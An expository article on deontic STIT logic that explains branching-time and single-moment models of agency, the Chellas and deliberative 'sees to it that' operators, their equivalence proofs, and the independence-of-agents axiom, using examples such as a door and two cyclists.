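# Deontic STIT logic: choice and obligation at a single moment

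## What does "seeing to it that" mean in logic?

STIT (short for "sees to it that") logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about what agents bring about through their choices. Its central formula, [i]φ, means that agent i sees to it that φ, in the sense that the choice i makes now guarantees φ whatever other agents do and whatever happens by chance. Deontic STIT logic adds operators for duty, so formulas can express what a particular agent ought to see to. Much of the subject concerns everyday differences that grammar doesn't mark clearly, such as the difference between not shutting a door and deliberately leaving it open.

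*Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces the idea of "seeing to it that" to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making something not so. In 1957 the logician Stig Kanger put the words "sees to it that" inside a formula about obligation. Brian Chellas followed in 1969 with what Belnap believes is the first logic of agency with an explicit semantics, a rule that fixes when each sentence is true. A 1988 paper by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the version that gave the field its name.

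### Worlds, boxes and diamonds

Modal logic starts from ordinary propositional logic, with its "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that turn one sentence into another. The box □ stands for some kind of necessity and the diamond ◇ for the matching possibility. Each can be defined in terms of the other. For example, ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ, since φ is possible when its negation is not necessary.

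The usual semantics uses possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to its alternatives, and a valuation that specifies which simple sentences are true at each world. □φ is true at a world when φ is true at all its alternatives, and ◇φ is true when φ is true at one or more of them. A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model. Tautologies such as p ∨ ¬p are valid because of the meanings of "or" and "not" alone.

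Different relations give different logics. The important case here is an equivalence relation. Everything bears such a relation to itself; if a bears it to b, then b bears it to a; and if a bears it to b and b bears it to c, then a bears it to c. An example is "is on the same floor as" among the people in a building. An equivalence relation partitions its set, which means it divides the set into non-empty cells that don't overlap and together cover everything in it. In the example, each cell is the group of people on one floor.

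When the alternatives to a world are the members of its own cell, □φ is true at every world in the cell or at none, because a single world where φ is false makes □φ false at all of them. Three principles follow. The first, □φ → φ, holds because every world is among its own alternatives. The other two, □φ → □□φ and ¬□φ → □¬□φ, hold because □φ has the same truth value throughout the cell. Logicians call the resulting system S5.

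An operator □ is normal when it distributes over implication, so that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together yield □ψ, and applies to everything valid, so that □φ is valid whenever φ is. *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (Chellas 1992) breaks normality into smaller parts, so that a logic can keep some and drop others. Any operator that means "at all alternatives" is normal. Whether "sees to it that" should be normal is disputed, and the disagreement is mostly about whether agents see to it that tautologies are true.

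### An obligation that belongs to nobody

Standard deontic logic is the best-known logic of obligation. It treats "it ought to be that", written O here, as a normal necessity operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the system adds the principle Op → ¬O¬p to a normal modal logic, so that obligations never conflict. In the semantics, every world has at least one world that is acceptable from its standpoint, and Op is true at a world when p holds at all the worlds acceptable from it. The system omits the principle Op → p because people sometimes violate their obligations.

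Suppose Ann and Ben share an office, and the door ought to be shut at night. The formula O(the door is shut) is true if the door is shut at every acceptable world. This truth clause refers to worlds but not to agents, so the formula doesn't show whether the duty is Ann's, Ben's or the caretaker's, or whether nobody has a duty and a shut door would merely be a good thing.

Naming an agent inside a sentence does not settle whose duty it is. "Ben visits Ann" and "Ann receives a visit from Ben" are true at exactly the same worlds, so the obligation operator O applies to both or to neither. Yet Ben's duty to visit Ann differs from a duty of Ann's to get Ben to come. The formalism lacks a way to tie a sentence to the agent who makes it true.

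### Acts by their results

Belnap and Perloff proposed the phrase "sees to it that" to link an agent to a sentence. A sentence is agentive for an agent i when it reports something that i does. Their paraphrase thesis, as Belnap restates it, is that a sentence is agentive for i exactly when it is equivalent to "i sees to it that" followed by the same sentence. "Jones buttered the toast" is agentive for Jones because it is equivalent to "Jones saw to it that Jones buttered the toast". "Jones caught a cold" normally is not. Any sentence can follow "that", and the whole sentence still reports something the agent does. Ophelia can see to it that she gets herself to a nunnery, which is itself an action, or that she has flowers in her hair, which is a state of affairs.

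STIT logic identifies an act by its result and leaves out the means. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) contrasts "I bring it about that the computer is on" with "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button". STIT logic handles the first sentence, while the second is handled by dynamic logic, which computer scientists devised for reasoning about programs.

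The main rival in philosophy was Donald Davidson's treatment of actions as events. Davidson read "Brutus violently stabbed Caesar" as asserting that there was an event, that it was a stabbing of Caesar by Brutus, and that it was violent. This reading explains why the sentence implies that Brutus stabbed Caesar. Belnap objects that Davidson's account shows how an action sentence is put together, but not how it behaves inside a larger sentence, such as "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast" or "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". He thinks this is partly because events, unlike sentences, have no negations. A "not" can go inside or outside a stit operator. The formula [i]¬φ means that agent i sees to it that φ is false, while ¬[i]φ means only that agent i does not see to it that φ.

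Belnap concludes from this that the content of an obligation, prohibition or permission must always be an agentive sentence. If so, a theory of what agents are obliged to see to is a complete theory of obligation. McNamara instead takes the basic form of obligation to be that an agent is obliged to be such that p, where p need not report an act, and builds duties to act by combining this form with a separate operator for agency. Deontic STIT logic has mostly followed Belnap, beginning with *Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996), which presents an operator for what an agent ought to do against the background of Belnap and Perloff's account.

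### Moments, histories and choices

In Chellas's 1969 semantics, "i sees to it that φ" is true when φ holds at all worlds under i's control, or responsive to i's action. Belnap objected that nobody, in this or the work that followed, had explained the relation of control. The branching-time model is meant to explain it by deriving control from choice.

The logic starts with a set of moments and a relation "earlier than". The seminar notes *Session 8*, which follow John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, place four conditions on this relation. No moment is earlier than itself, the relation is transitive, and every moment has a later one. Finally, if two different moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. This last condition prevents branches from meeting again, so each moment has one past and may have many futures. The result looks like a tree growing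 upwards.

A history is a complete path through the tree, meaning a linearly ordered set of moments to which no other moment can be added without breaking the order. H_m is the set of histories that pass through moment m.

Take an agent i who stands at an open door at moment m. Agent i can close it or leave it, and half a minute later a gust of wind may or may not come, strong enough to shut the door if it is still open. Four histories pass through m:

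- h1: i closes the door, and the wind blows.
- h2: i closes the door, and the air stays still.
- h3: i leaves the door, and the wind blows it shut.
- h4: i leaves the door, the air stays still, and the door stays open.

Let p be the sentence "the door will be shut a minute from now". Whether p is true at m depends on how things go on, so sentences have truth values at pairs of a moment and a history, written m/h. Here p is true at m/h1, m/h2 and m/h3, and false at m/h4.

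□φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in H_m. In that case φ is settled true, which means that nothing anyone does at m can alter it. ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one history through m. In the example, p and ¬p are both possible, so neither is settled.

For each agent and each moment, the model partitions the histories through that moment into choice cells. An agent who chooses confines the future to one cell but usually cannot pick out a single history within it. At m, agent i has the cells {h1, h2}, for closing the door, and {h3, h4}, for leaving it open. If a single cell contains every history through the moment, the agent has no real choice. Belnap suspects that most people are in this position most of the time, and certainly when they are asleep.

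The cells must meet two conditions. The first, "no choice between undivided histories", requires histories that are undivided at m to lie in the same cell. Two histories are undivided at m when they share some moment later than m. The gust comes half a minute after m, so h3 and h4 are still undivided at m. Agent i therefore has no choice at m that contains h3 and excludes h4, and no one can choose at m to leave the door and have the wind shut it.

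The other condition, independence of agents, matters only when there are several agents. For agents 1 to n, any selection of one cell per agent, K₁ to Kₙ, must have at least one history in common, so the intersection K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ is never empty. If a second agent j can open a window or leave it closed at the same moment, the model must contain a history for each of the four combinations of door and window. Belnap calls the condition "Something Happens" and credits both it and the condition on undivided histories to Franz von Kutschera's 1986 work.

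The independence condition is more questionable than it looks. Herzig and colleagues imagine two people in front of a doorway too narrow for both at once. Each can get through if the other stands still, and both can decide to try, but they cannot both succeed. The condition is therefore easier to accept if a cell stands for a choice or an attempt rather than a completed deed.

### Three ways to see to something

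Write C_i(m/h) for the cell of agent i at m that contains h, and m/h ⊨ φ for "φ is true at m/h". The Chellas stit, which is the operator [i] itself, has this clause:

m/h ⊨ [i]φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every history h′ in C_i(m/h).

The deliberative stit, written [i]ᵈ here, keeps that positive condition and adds a negative one:

m/h ⊨ [i]ᵈφ if and only if m/h ⊨ [i]φ and, for some history h″ in H_m, φ is false at m/h″.

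[i]ᵈφ is equivalent to [i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ. The agent guarantees φ, and φ was not settled regardless of the agent's choice. Both conditions compare histories at the moment m, so a model can have just one moment.

Belnap reports that Horty introduced the deliberative operator in discussion, and that von Kutschera had given its semantics in 1986. The Chellas stit, [i], differs slightly from Chellas's 1969 operator. Chellas required the histories under an agent's control to share the same past, but not necessarily the same present, and did not require control to be an equivalence relation. The Chellas stit instead uses the relation of being in the same choice cell, which is an equivalence relation, so [i] obeys all the laws of S5, including [i]φ → [i][i]φ, which the 1969 operator lacks.

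Belnap and Perloff's own 1988 operator, the achievement stit, is a third kind. Agent i has seen to it that φ if an earlier choice by i guaranteed that φ would hold at the present time, and φ is false at this same time on some other history that was open when i made the choice. To compare the same time across histories, the model needs instants, or clock times, that cut across the whole tree. At the minute mark on h1 and h2, i has seen to it that the door is shut. The door is also shut on h3, but i has not seen to it there, because i's choice to leave the door alone also allowed h4.

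This operator is awkward because it depends on an earlier choice. Belnap describes a runner who covers a mile in exactly ten minutes and could have dropped out at any moment along the way. No single earlier choice guaranteed the finish, so Belnap has to attribute it to a whole chain of choices. Chellas found that, because time passes between the choice and the result, an agent can count as now seeing to it that something was once so, without having seen to it at any time in the past. The Chellas and deliberative operators avoid this gap because they take effect at the moment of choice.

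### The door worked out

The table gives the values at m for p ("the door will be shut a minute from now") and for the tautology p ∨ ¬p.

| History | p | [i]p | ◇¬p | [i]ᵈp | [i](p ∨ ¬p) | [i]ᵈ(p ∨ ¬p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: closes, wind | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| h2: closes, still | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| h3: leaves, wind | true | false | true | false | true | false |
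| h4: leaves, still | false | false | true | false | true | false |

On h1 and h2 the chosen cell is {h1, h2}, and p is true at both members, so [i]p is true. Since p is false at h4, p was not settled, so [i]ᵈp is also true. On h3 the wind shuts the door, but i does not see to it that the door is shut, because the cell is {h3, h4} and p is false at h4. On h4 the door stays open, but i does not see to that either, because h3 is in the same cell. Agent i can leave the door alone, but no available choice guarantees that it stays open.

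On h3 and h4, i refrains from seeing to it that p under both definitions of refraining discussed in the seminar notes *Session 9*. On the first, the agent does not see to it that φ but could have. On the second, the agent sees to it that he or she does not see to it that φ, written [i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ. The two definitions are equivalent for the deliberative operator.

The Chellas and deliberative columns agree for p itself, but they differ when the result is settled. If the door has a spring that shuts it within the minute, p is true on all four histories. Then [i]p is true on all four, even where i walks away, and [i]ᵈp is false on all four, even where i pulls the door closed by hand. The second result may seem too strict, but if the spring is slow, an agent who pulls the door closed still deliberately sees to it that the door will be shut ten seconds from now.

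A tautology is true at every moment-history pair, and hence at every member of any cell. It therefore satisfies the Chellas clause, and every agent sees to it that p ∨ ¬p on every history. The deliberative clause also requires a history on which the sentence is false. No such history exists for a tautology, so no agent ever deliberatively sees to one, which means that [i]ᵈ, unlike [i], is not a normal operator.

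A similar difference arises for things beyond the agent's control. Let q be "the wind will blow". Agent i does not see to q on any history. Under the Chellas clause, i nonetheless sees to it that i does not see to q, by the S5 law ¬[i]φ → [i]¬[i]φ. In Belnap's example, you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but nothing you did amounted to not seeing to it. The deliberative operator gives the same result as Belnap's example, because it was settled all along that i would not see to q.

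So far the deliberative operator sounds closer to English, but it is not normal. Seeing to φ ∧ ψ does not imply seeing to φ and seeing to ψ, since one of the two may be settled. Belnap welcomes this, because "I see to it that an injured man is bandaged" should not imply "I see to it that there is an injured man." Chellas replies that the first sentence really means that there is an injured man and I see to it that he is bandaged, which does not imply that I injured anyone. This reply answers the example but not the general point about settled conjuncts.

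Chellas's own position in 1992 fits neither operator. By then, Chellas found it "difficult to believe" that every agent sees to whatever is settled, but also that nobody ever sees to a tautology. On this view, an agent who sees to anything trivially sees to the tautologies that follow from it, so only an agent who sees to nothing fails to see to them.

The choice of operator matters less for building a logic than the argument suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) points out that the two operators are interdefinable once the language contains □. The deliberative [i]ᵈφ is equivalent to [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, and [i]φ is equivalent to [i]ᵈφ ∨ □φ. One can therefore take the normal operator [i] as basic, use all of S5 in proofs, and add ◇¬φ wherever it matters that the agent made a difference.

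## Why can a single moment replace a branching tree?

The clauses for □φ and [i]φ compare m/h only with other pairs at the same moment m, so evaluating these formulas doesn't involve any earlier or later moment. In the door example, the gust came half a minute after the choice, yet every entry in the table depended only on which histories pass through m, which of them share a cell, and on which of them p is true. A model that contains only these facts must give the same table. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses such models because its language concerns instantaneous choice and cannot describe the rest of a tree.

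### The single-moment model

A single-moment model for agents 1 to n has three parts:

- a non-empty set W of worlds;
- an equivalence relation R_i on W for each agent i;
- a valuation V, which assigns to each atom the set of worlds where it is true. An atom is a letter such as p that stands for a sentence without logical operators.

R_i(w), the set of worlds to which R_i relates w, is the choice cell of agent i at w. The relations must also satisfy independence of agents, which means that for any worlds w₁, …, wₙ in W, the intersection R₁(w₁) ∩ … ∩ Rₙ(wₙ) is not empty. Picking a world for each agent picks a cell for each agent, so this is the same condition as in the tree.

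W represents the moment, and each world in W is one complete way things could turn out there. The agents' choices together narrow W to one intersection of cells. If several worlds remain in it, chance determines which one occurs.

The truth clauses are these, with w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at w":

- w ⊨ p if and only if w is in V(p).
- w ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at w.
- w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if w ⊨ φ and w ⊨ ψ.
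- w ⊨ □φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every world v in W.
- w ⊨ [i]φ if and only if v ⊨ φ for every world v in R_i(w).

This is a relational semantics, also called Kripke semantics after Saul Kripke. It is the ordinary possible-worlds semantics for modal logic, with one relation per agent and a □ that quantifies over all worlds. The deliberative stit needs no clause of its own because it is still defined as [i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, credit the semantics to Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga.

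### From a tree to a moment, and back

A formula is satisfiable in a class of models if it is true somewhere in one of them. Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved that a formula without tense operators is satisfiable in branching-time models if and only if it is satisfiable in single-moment models. They did this by converting each kind of model into the other.

Given a moment m in a branching-time model, let the worlds be the histories through m, so that W = H_m. Let R_i relate h to h′ when both belong to the same cell of agent i at m, and put h in V(p) when p is true at m/h. Each R_i is an equivalence relation because the cells partition H_m. Independence holds in the new model because it held at m in the tree.

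It remains to show that every formula φ is true at the world h exactly when it was true at m/h. The proof is by induction on the structure of φ. We first check the claim for atoms, then show for each operator that if the claim holds for the smaller formulas, it also holds for the formula the operator builds from them.

- For an atom, the property holds by the definition of V.
- For ¬φ, assume that φ has the same truth value at h and at m/h. Then so does ¬φ. The argument for φ ∧ ψ is similar.
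- For □φ, assume that φ has the same truth value at h′ and at m/h′, for every h′. In the new model, □φ is true at h when φ is true at every member of W. Since W is H_m, this is the condition for □φ to be true at m/h.
- For [i]φ, the same reasoning applies to the cell R_i(h), which is the old cell C_i(m/h).

Every formula contains finitely many operators, so these steps reach all of them.

In the other direction, we can turn a single-moment model into a small tree. Take a new object m₀ as the root, and make each world in W a moment directly after it, with no world before another. Each history then consists of m₀ and one world w, and we call it h_w. At m₀, put h_v and h_w in the same cell of agent i exactly when R_i relates v to w. Each later moment lies on only one history, so every agent has only one cell there. Make p true at m₀/h_w exactly when w is in V(p). The same induction shows that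 w ⊨ φ if and only if m₀/h_w ⊨ φ. The values of atoms at the later moments don't matter, because no formula without tense depends on them when evaluated at m₀.

This structure is a tree, since m₀ is the only moment that precedes any other. Herzig and Schwarzentruber leave the condition "no choice between undivided histories" out of their definition because they consider it irrelevant without tense operators. The new tree satisfies it anyway, because two different histories share no moment after m₀. Some definitions also require every moment to have a later one. Replacing each final moment w with an endless chain of moments meets that requirement and changes nothing at m₀.

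The two classes of models therefore have the same valid formulas. If φ is false somewhere in a tree, then ¬φ is true there, so ¬φ is also true somewhere in a single-moment model, and φ is false at that point. The converse holds for the same reason.

Converting the tree to a single-moment model and back does not recover the original tree, however. In the door example, h3 and h4 stay together until the gust comes or fails to come. The single-moment model has four worlds but does not record when histories part, so all four branches of the tree built from it separate immediately after m₀. The original tree rules out a choice between h3 and h4 because they are undivided at m. In the rebuilt tree, i lacks that choice only because the construction copied the old cells. No formula without tense can express this difference. Van Berkel and Lyon make this point about the condition on undivided histories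 in *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics*.

### Two cyclists, drawn both ways

Lyon and van Berkel give an example with two agents and four worlds. Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other on a two-lane road, and each can keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely. Otherwise they collide. As a single-moment model, the situation is a grid:

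| | Jade keeps left | Jade keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kai keeps left** | w1: no collision | w2: collision |
| **Kai keeps right** | w3: collision | w4: no collision |

Jade's choice cells are the columns, {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. Kai's are the rows, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Every column intersects every row, so the model satisfies independence.

The construction turns the grid into this tree, which grows upwards from the root:

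```
w1     w2     w3     w4
   \     \   /     /
      \   \ /   /
          m0
```

The history that ends in w1 is called h1, and so on. At m₀, Jade's cells are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}, and Kai's are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}.

Suppose both cyclists keep left, and let c be "Jade and Kai collide". In the grid, c is false at w1, but Jade does not see to it that c is false, because Jade's column also contains w3, where c is true. In the tree, c is false at m₀/h1, but Jade's cell also contains h3, and c is true at m₀/h3. So [Jade]¬c is false in both. ◇[Jade]¬c is also false, because each column contains a collision, which means that Jade has no choice that guarantees safety, and neither does Kai.

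Jade and Kai can guarantee it together, because if both keep left, the only world in both their cells is w1. A logic with group operators expresses this by defining a group's cell as the intersection of its members' cells. Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved the equivalence for that richer language, and the result for individual agents is a special case.

### An earlier route through axioms

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) had already arrived at relational models without converting any model into another. Ming Xu had earlier produced a list of axioms and proved that the formulas derivable from it are exactly those valid in branching-time models. Balbiani and colleagues found a simpler list for two or more agents that yields the same formulas, and proved that these are also exactly the formulas valid in a certain class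 of relational models. The two classes of models therefore agree on what is valid.

For finitely many agents, a general theorem takes us from the axioms to relational models. The axioms belong to a class named after the logician Henrik Sahlqvist, and the theorem gives a matching condition on relations for every axiom in that class. The theorem doesn't apply to infinitely many agents, so Balbiani and colleagues prove that case separately.

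Their models satisfy the general permutation property. Suppose a world v can be reached from a world w in two steps, each within some agent's cell. Then for each agent n there must be a world u that lies in n's cell at w and in every other agent's cell at v, so that n chooses as in w while everybody else chooses as in v. Take w1, where both cyclists keep left, and w4, where both keep right. If n is Jade, then u is w3, where Jade keeps left and Kai keeps right. Applying the property once for each agent yields any combination of their choices, so with finitely many agents it amounts to independence among worlds connected in this way.

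These models have no separate relation for □. With two or more agents they don't need one, because every world at a moment can be reached from any other in two steps, the first within one agent's cell and the second within another agent's. The operator □ can therefore abbreviate two stit operators in a row, one for each of these two agents. This fails with a single agent, because steps within that agent's cells never leave the starting cell. Herzig and Schwarzentruber's direct construction also works for one agent.

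According to Troquard's thesis, *Independent agents in branching time*, the simpler axioms made the simpler semantics possible and also revealed a link with product logics. A product logic describes worlds that have several coordinates, with an operator for varying each coordinate. Balbiani and colleagues showed that two-agent STIT logic is the product of S5 with itself. Any satisfiable formula about two agents is therefore satisfiable in a model whose worlds form a grid, which is why grids like the cyclists' are so useful.

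### Several moments side by side

Models in Balbiani and colleagues' class may contain worlds that no sequence of steps connects, and such worlds belong to different moments. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) makes this division explicit in its basic frames, where an equivalence relation R_□ partitions W into moments. Each R_i holds only between worlds that R_□ also relates, so no choice cell extends across two moments. Independence applies only to cells at the same moment, and □φ is true at w when φ is true at every world in R_□(w). A model has a single moment when R_□ relates every world to every other.

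In basic STIT, the language with □ and [i] but no duties or tenses, a formula's truth value at a world never depends on other moments. Suppose we pick a world w and delete every world outside R_□(w), which leaves a single-moment model. The truth of □φ or [i]φ at a remaining world depends only on worlds at the same moment, and all of these remain. By another induction, every formula keeps its truth value at each remaining world. Logicians call the smaller model a point-generated submodel because it contains exactly the worlds that the operators can reach from a single point, here w.

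*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) includes a model with eight worlds spread over three moments, which shows what the deletion removes. At the first moment, which consists of worlds w1 to w4, agent 1 can choose between {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. The atom q is true at w1 and w2 but false at w3, so at w1 the agent deliberatively sees to it that q. This reasoning uses none of the worlds at the two later moments, so deleting them does not change the status of q.

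In models like Lorini and Sartor's, a world can replace a moment-history pair because the two correspond one to one. A history is an ordered line of worlds, and each world lies at one moment and on one history. A moment and a history that passes through it share exactly one world. Within a single moment, worlds therefore correspond one to one with histories.

A single moment is not enough if the language has operators that refer beyond it. Tense operators do this directly, and an obligation operator can too. In van Berkel and Lyon's basic frames, for example, the ideal worlds that determine an agent's duties may lie outside the moment of choice, so deleting them could change those duties. The usual deontic STIT logic avoids this problem by requiring ideal worlds to belong to the moment.

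### What an atom stands for

The equivalence depends on evaluating atoms at moment-history pairs, so that an atom can be true on one history through m and false on another, as p was in the door example. It might seem more natural for an atom's truth value to depend only on the moment, since the door is either open at m or it isn't, whatever happens next.

If the truth of atoms depended only on the moment, every atom would be settled true or settled false, and so would every other formula without tense. Negation and conjunction cannot introduce a difference between worlds, and □φ always has the same value throughout a moment. If φ has one value throughout the moment, it has that value throughout every cell, so [i]φ has the same value as φ. The formulas φ, [i]φ and □φ would therefore all be equivalent, and nobody would ever deliberatively see to anything. In the cyclists' case, c would be true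 at all four worlds or false at all four, whichever side each cyclist chose.

Ciuni and Lorini (2018), in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*, report that STIT logicians do not generally require the worlds of one moment to agree on atoms. The requirement is standard in two other logics of branching time, the "Ockhamist" logic that goes back to Arthur Prior and CTL*, which computer scientists use to describe how a system's states can develop. Those logics can still distinguish the histories through a moment because they have tense operators. Let Fp mean that p will be true at some later moment of the history. Even if p has a single value at a moment m, Fp may be true on one history through m and false on another, so an agent can still see to it that Fp. Ciuni and Lorini impose the requirement on their own models, which have tense operators.

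The small tree from the equivalence proof shows how the two conventions are related. Suppose atoms may depend only on moments. Then p must have a single value at m₀, but its value can vary across the later moments w. Let p be true at the moment w exactly when it was true at the world w in the single-moment model. Then Fp is true at m₀/h_w exactly when p was true at the world w. Replacing every atom p in a formula with Fp gives a formula with the same truth value at m₀/h_w as the original had at the world w.

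An atom in a single-moment model thus corresponds to a statement about what comes after the choice. This is why p in the door example was "the door will be shut a minute from now", which i's choice could affect. "The door is open now" can also be an atom, but it is true on all four histories at m, and nothing i does at m can change that.

The formal definition does not enforce this reading. V may assign any set of worlds to any atom, so the modeller has to ensure that facts about the present have the same truth value at every world. The logic also cannot express how long a result takes. Ciuni and Lorini think it reasonable to assume a gap in time between a choice and its outcome, and they count the ability to express that gap as an advantage of adding tense. Without tense, the same atom p can represent a door shutting immediately or a door shutting next year.

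### Does a model without time still represent action?

The argument for keeping the tree comes from metaphysics. Belnap, Perloff and Xu set out their theory in *Facing the Future* (2001), whose PhilArchive summary describes actions as founded on choices by agents "who face an open future". On this view the world is indeterministic, so several futures are possible at the moment of choice given the same past. The tree depicts this directly, and an agent who chooses rules out some of those futures.

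A single-moment model contains none of this. Its worlds are alternatives to each other, but the model does not represent why, and they need not share a past. Belnap complained that Chellas's early semantics used an unexplained relation of control. One could make the same complaint about R_i.

An example with cards shows that the complaint has some force. Two players each draw one card from a separate pack and look at it in private. Let the worlds be the possible pairs of cards, and let R_i relate two worlds when player i holds the same card in both. These are equivalence relations, and they are independent because any card from one pack can go with any card from the other. So this is a single-moment model, even though nobody in it has chosen anything. Here [i]φ means that φ holds in every deal compatible with i's card, that is, that i knows that φ. The formal conditions on a single-moment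 model therefore do not distinguish choice from other things with the same structure, such as knowledge.

A tree narrows the possible readings of an agent's cells but does not settle which is right. The condition on undivided histories lets the cells separate histories only where those histories part, and a single-moment model has no such condition. But the cells are primitive in a tree too, so one must still interpret them as choices. The branching of histories alone does not show which divisions are due to an agent.

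Using a single moment instead of a branching tree makes reasoning easier without changing the tenseless conclusions. Lyon and van Berkel compare their system of proof rules with one that Sara Negri and Edi Pavlović published in 2020, which builds branching-time structures into its rules. Lyon and van Berkel use relational models instead, so they need significantly fewer rules, and the rules are simpler. The standard methods of modal logic also apply directly to relational models. For a single simultaneous decision, such as the cyclists', a grid is easier to check than a tree. The grid resembles the table that game theorists draw for a game in which all players move at once, but it has no payoffs.

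The equivalence result lets someone accept both arguments, because the tree neither adds nor removes valid tenseless formulas. One can regard worlds as histories in an indeterministic tree and still use single-moment models for proofs. Van Berkel and Lyon's work on temporal STIT supports this combination. They hold that the logic rests on an implicit temporal intuition, so they tested the tenseless axioms against relational models in which every world lies on a timeline. The usual method of proving completeness did not work, because the tenseless axioms impose no temporal order on the model it constructs. Using a different construction, they proved that every tenseless formula valid in these temporal models is derivable from the tenseless axioms.

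A single moment is not enough for questions about several moments. Lorini and Sartor, for example, analyse how one agent influences another by changing the options the other will have later, which takes at least two successive choices. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini 2013) had already added past and future tense while keeping worlds as the basic elements, but this required further relations for the order of time and a version of the condition on undivided histories. Adding tense also removes the exact match with trees. Ciuni and Lorini show that three relational semantics for the language with tense agree with one another but not with the original branching-time models.

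## What follows when several agents choose at the same moment?

The cyclists' grid has a world for every combination of Jade's and Kai's choices, because independence of agents requires one. Most of the distinctive features of multi-agent STIT logic, and most of the disputes about it, come from this requirement.

### The axioms

An axiom system consists of formulas to start from and rules for deriving others. Ming Xu published the standard system for basic STIT in 1998. In the version that Balbiani and colleagues give, which takes the Chellas stit as basic, the axioms for agents 1 to n are the propositional tautologies and the following:

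- The S5 axioms for □. Whatever is settled is true, and it is always settled whether something is settled.
- The S5 axioms for each [i]. Whatever an agent sees to is true, and an agent who does not see to something sees to it that he or she does not.
- □φ → [i]φ. Every agent sees to whatever is settled.
- (◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ). If each agent can see to some result, all of them can do so together.

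One rule derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. The other derives □φ from any φ that is already a theorem.

The last axiom expresses independence. To see why it is valid for two agents, suppose that φ₁ holds throughout some cell of agent 1 and φ₂ throughout some cell of agent 2. The two cells share a world, where agent 1 sees to φ₁ and agent 2 sees to φ₂. The agents have to be different, because Jade can keep left and can keep right but cannot do both.

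### Seeing to it that someone else sees to it

Suppose agent 1 sees to it that agent 2 sees to it that φ. Given independence, φ must have been settled anyway:

[1][2]φ → □φ

The proof from the axioms takes five steps.

1. Assume [1][2]φ. Whatever is true is possible, so ◇[1][2]φ.
2. Suppose that φ is not settled, so that ◇¬φ. Agent 2 does not see to φ where φ is false, so ◇¬[2]φ.
3. By S5, ¬[2]φ implies [2]¬[2]φ, so ◇[2]¬[2]φ.
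4. Agent 1 can therefore see to [2]φ, and agent 2 can see to ¬[2]φ. By independence they can do so together: ◇([1][2]φ ∧ [2]¬[2]φ).
5. Whatever agents see to is true, so ◇([2]φ ∧ ¬[2]φ). This is a contradiction, so φ is settled after all.

Only step 4 uses independence. In a model, the same reasoning starts from a world w where [1][2]φ is true and any other world v. By independence, agent 1's cell at w and agent 2's cell at v share a world u. Since u is in agent 1's cell at w, [2]φ is true at u. Agent 2 has the same cell at u as at v, so φ is true at v.

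Conversely, if φ is settled, it is also settled that agent 2 sees to φ, so agent 1 sees to it that agent 2 sees to φ. Hence □φ is equivalent to both [1][2]φ and [2][1]φ, so a logic with at least two agents can define □ instead of taking it as basic.

Balbiani and colleagues replace Xu's independence axiom with the theorem. Let ⟨i⟩φ abbreviate ¬[i]¬φ, which means that φ is true somewhere in the cell i has chosen. For two agents, the new axiom is ◇φ → ⟨2⟩⟨1⟩φ, which is the theorem rewritten with diamonds and with the agents in the other order. To recover Xu's axiom, suppose that ◇[1]φ₁ and ◇[2]φ₂, and consider a world where [2]φ₂ is true. The new axiom gives ⟨2⟩⟨1⟩[1]φ₁ there, which S5 reduces to ⟨2⟩[1]φ₁. So agent 1 sees to φ₁ somewhere in agent 2's cell, and agent 2 sees to φ₂ throughout that cell. Anyone who accepts the other axioms and independence for two agents must therefore accept the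 theorem.

For n agents the replacement is ◇φ → ⟨n⟩(⟨1⟩φ ∧ … ∧ ⟨n−1⟩φ). Balbiani and colleagues proved that it is valid but reported that they could not find a derivation from Xu's axioms. The five steps above can be extended to give a derivation. If φ is possible, each agent i from 1 to n−1 can see to it that ⟨i⟩φ, because φ implies ⟨i⟩φ, which in S5 implies [i]⟨i⟩φ. If agent n could see to it that these formulas are not all true, independence would again give a contradictory world.

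### Commands, threats and prevention

The theorem seems to conflict with ordinary life, where officers make soldiers march and parents get children to go to bed. The conflict is stronger with the deliberative stit. Agent 2 deliberatively sees to φ only if φ is not settled, so agent 1 can never see to it that agent 2 deliberatively sees to anything.

Agents cannot prevent each other's choices either. By S5, ¬[2]φ is equivalent to [2]¬[2]φ, so the theorem yields [1]¬[2]φ → □¬[2]φ. Agent 1 sees to it that agent 2 does not see to φ only if agent 2 had no way of seeing to φ. Lyon and van Berkel explain independence the same way, as the condition that no agent can keep another from exercising an available choice.

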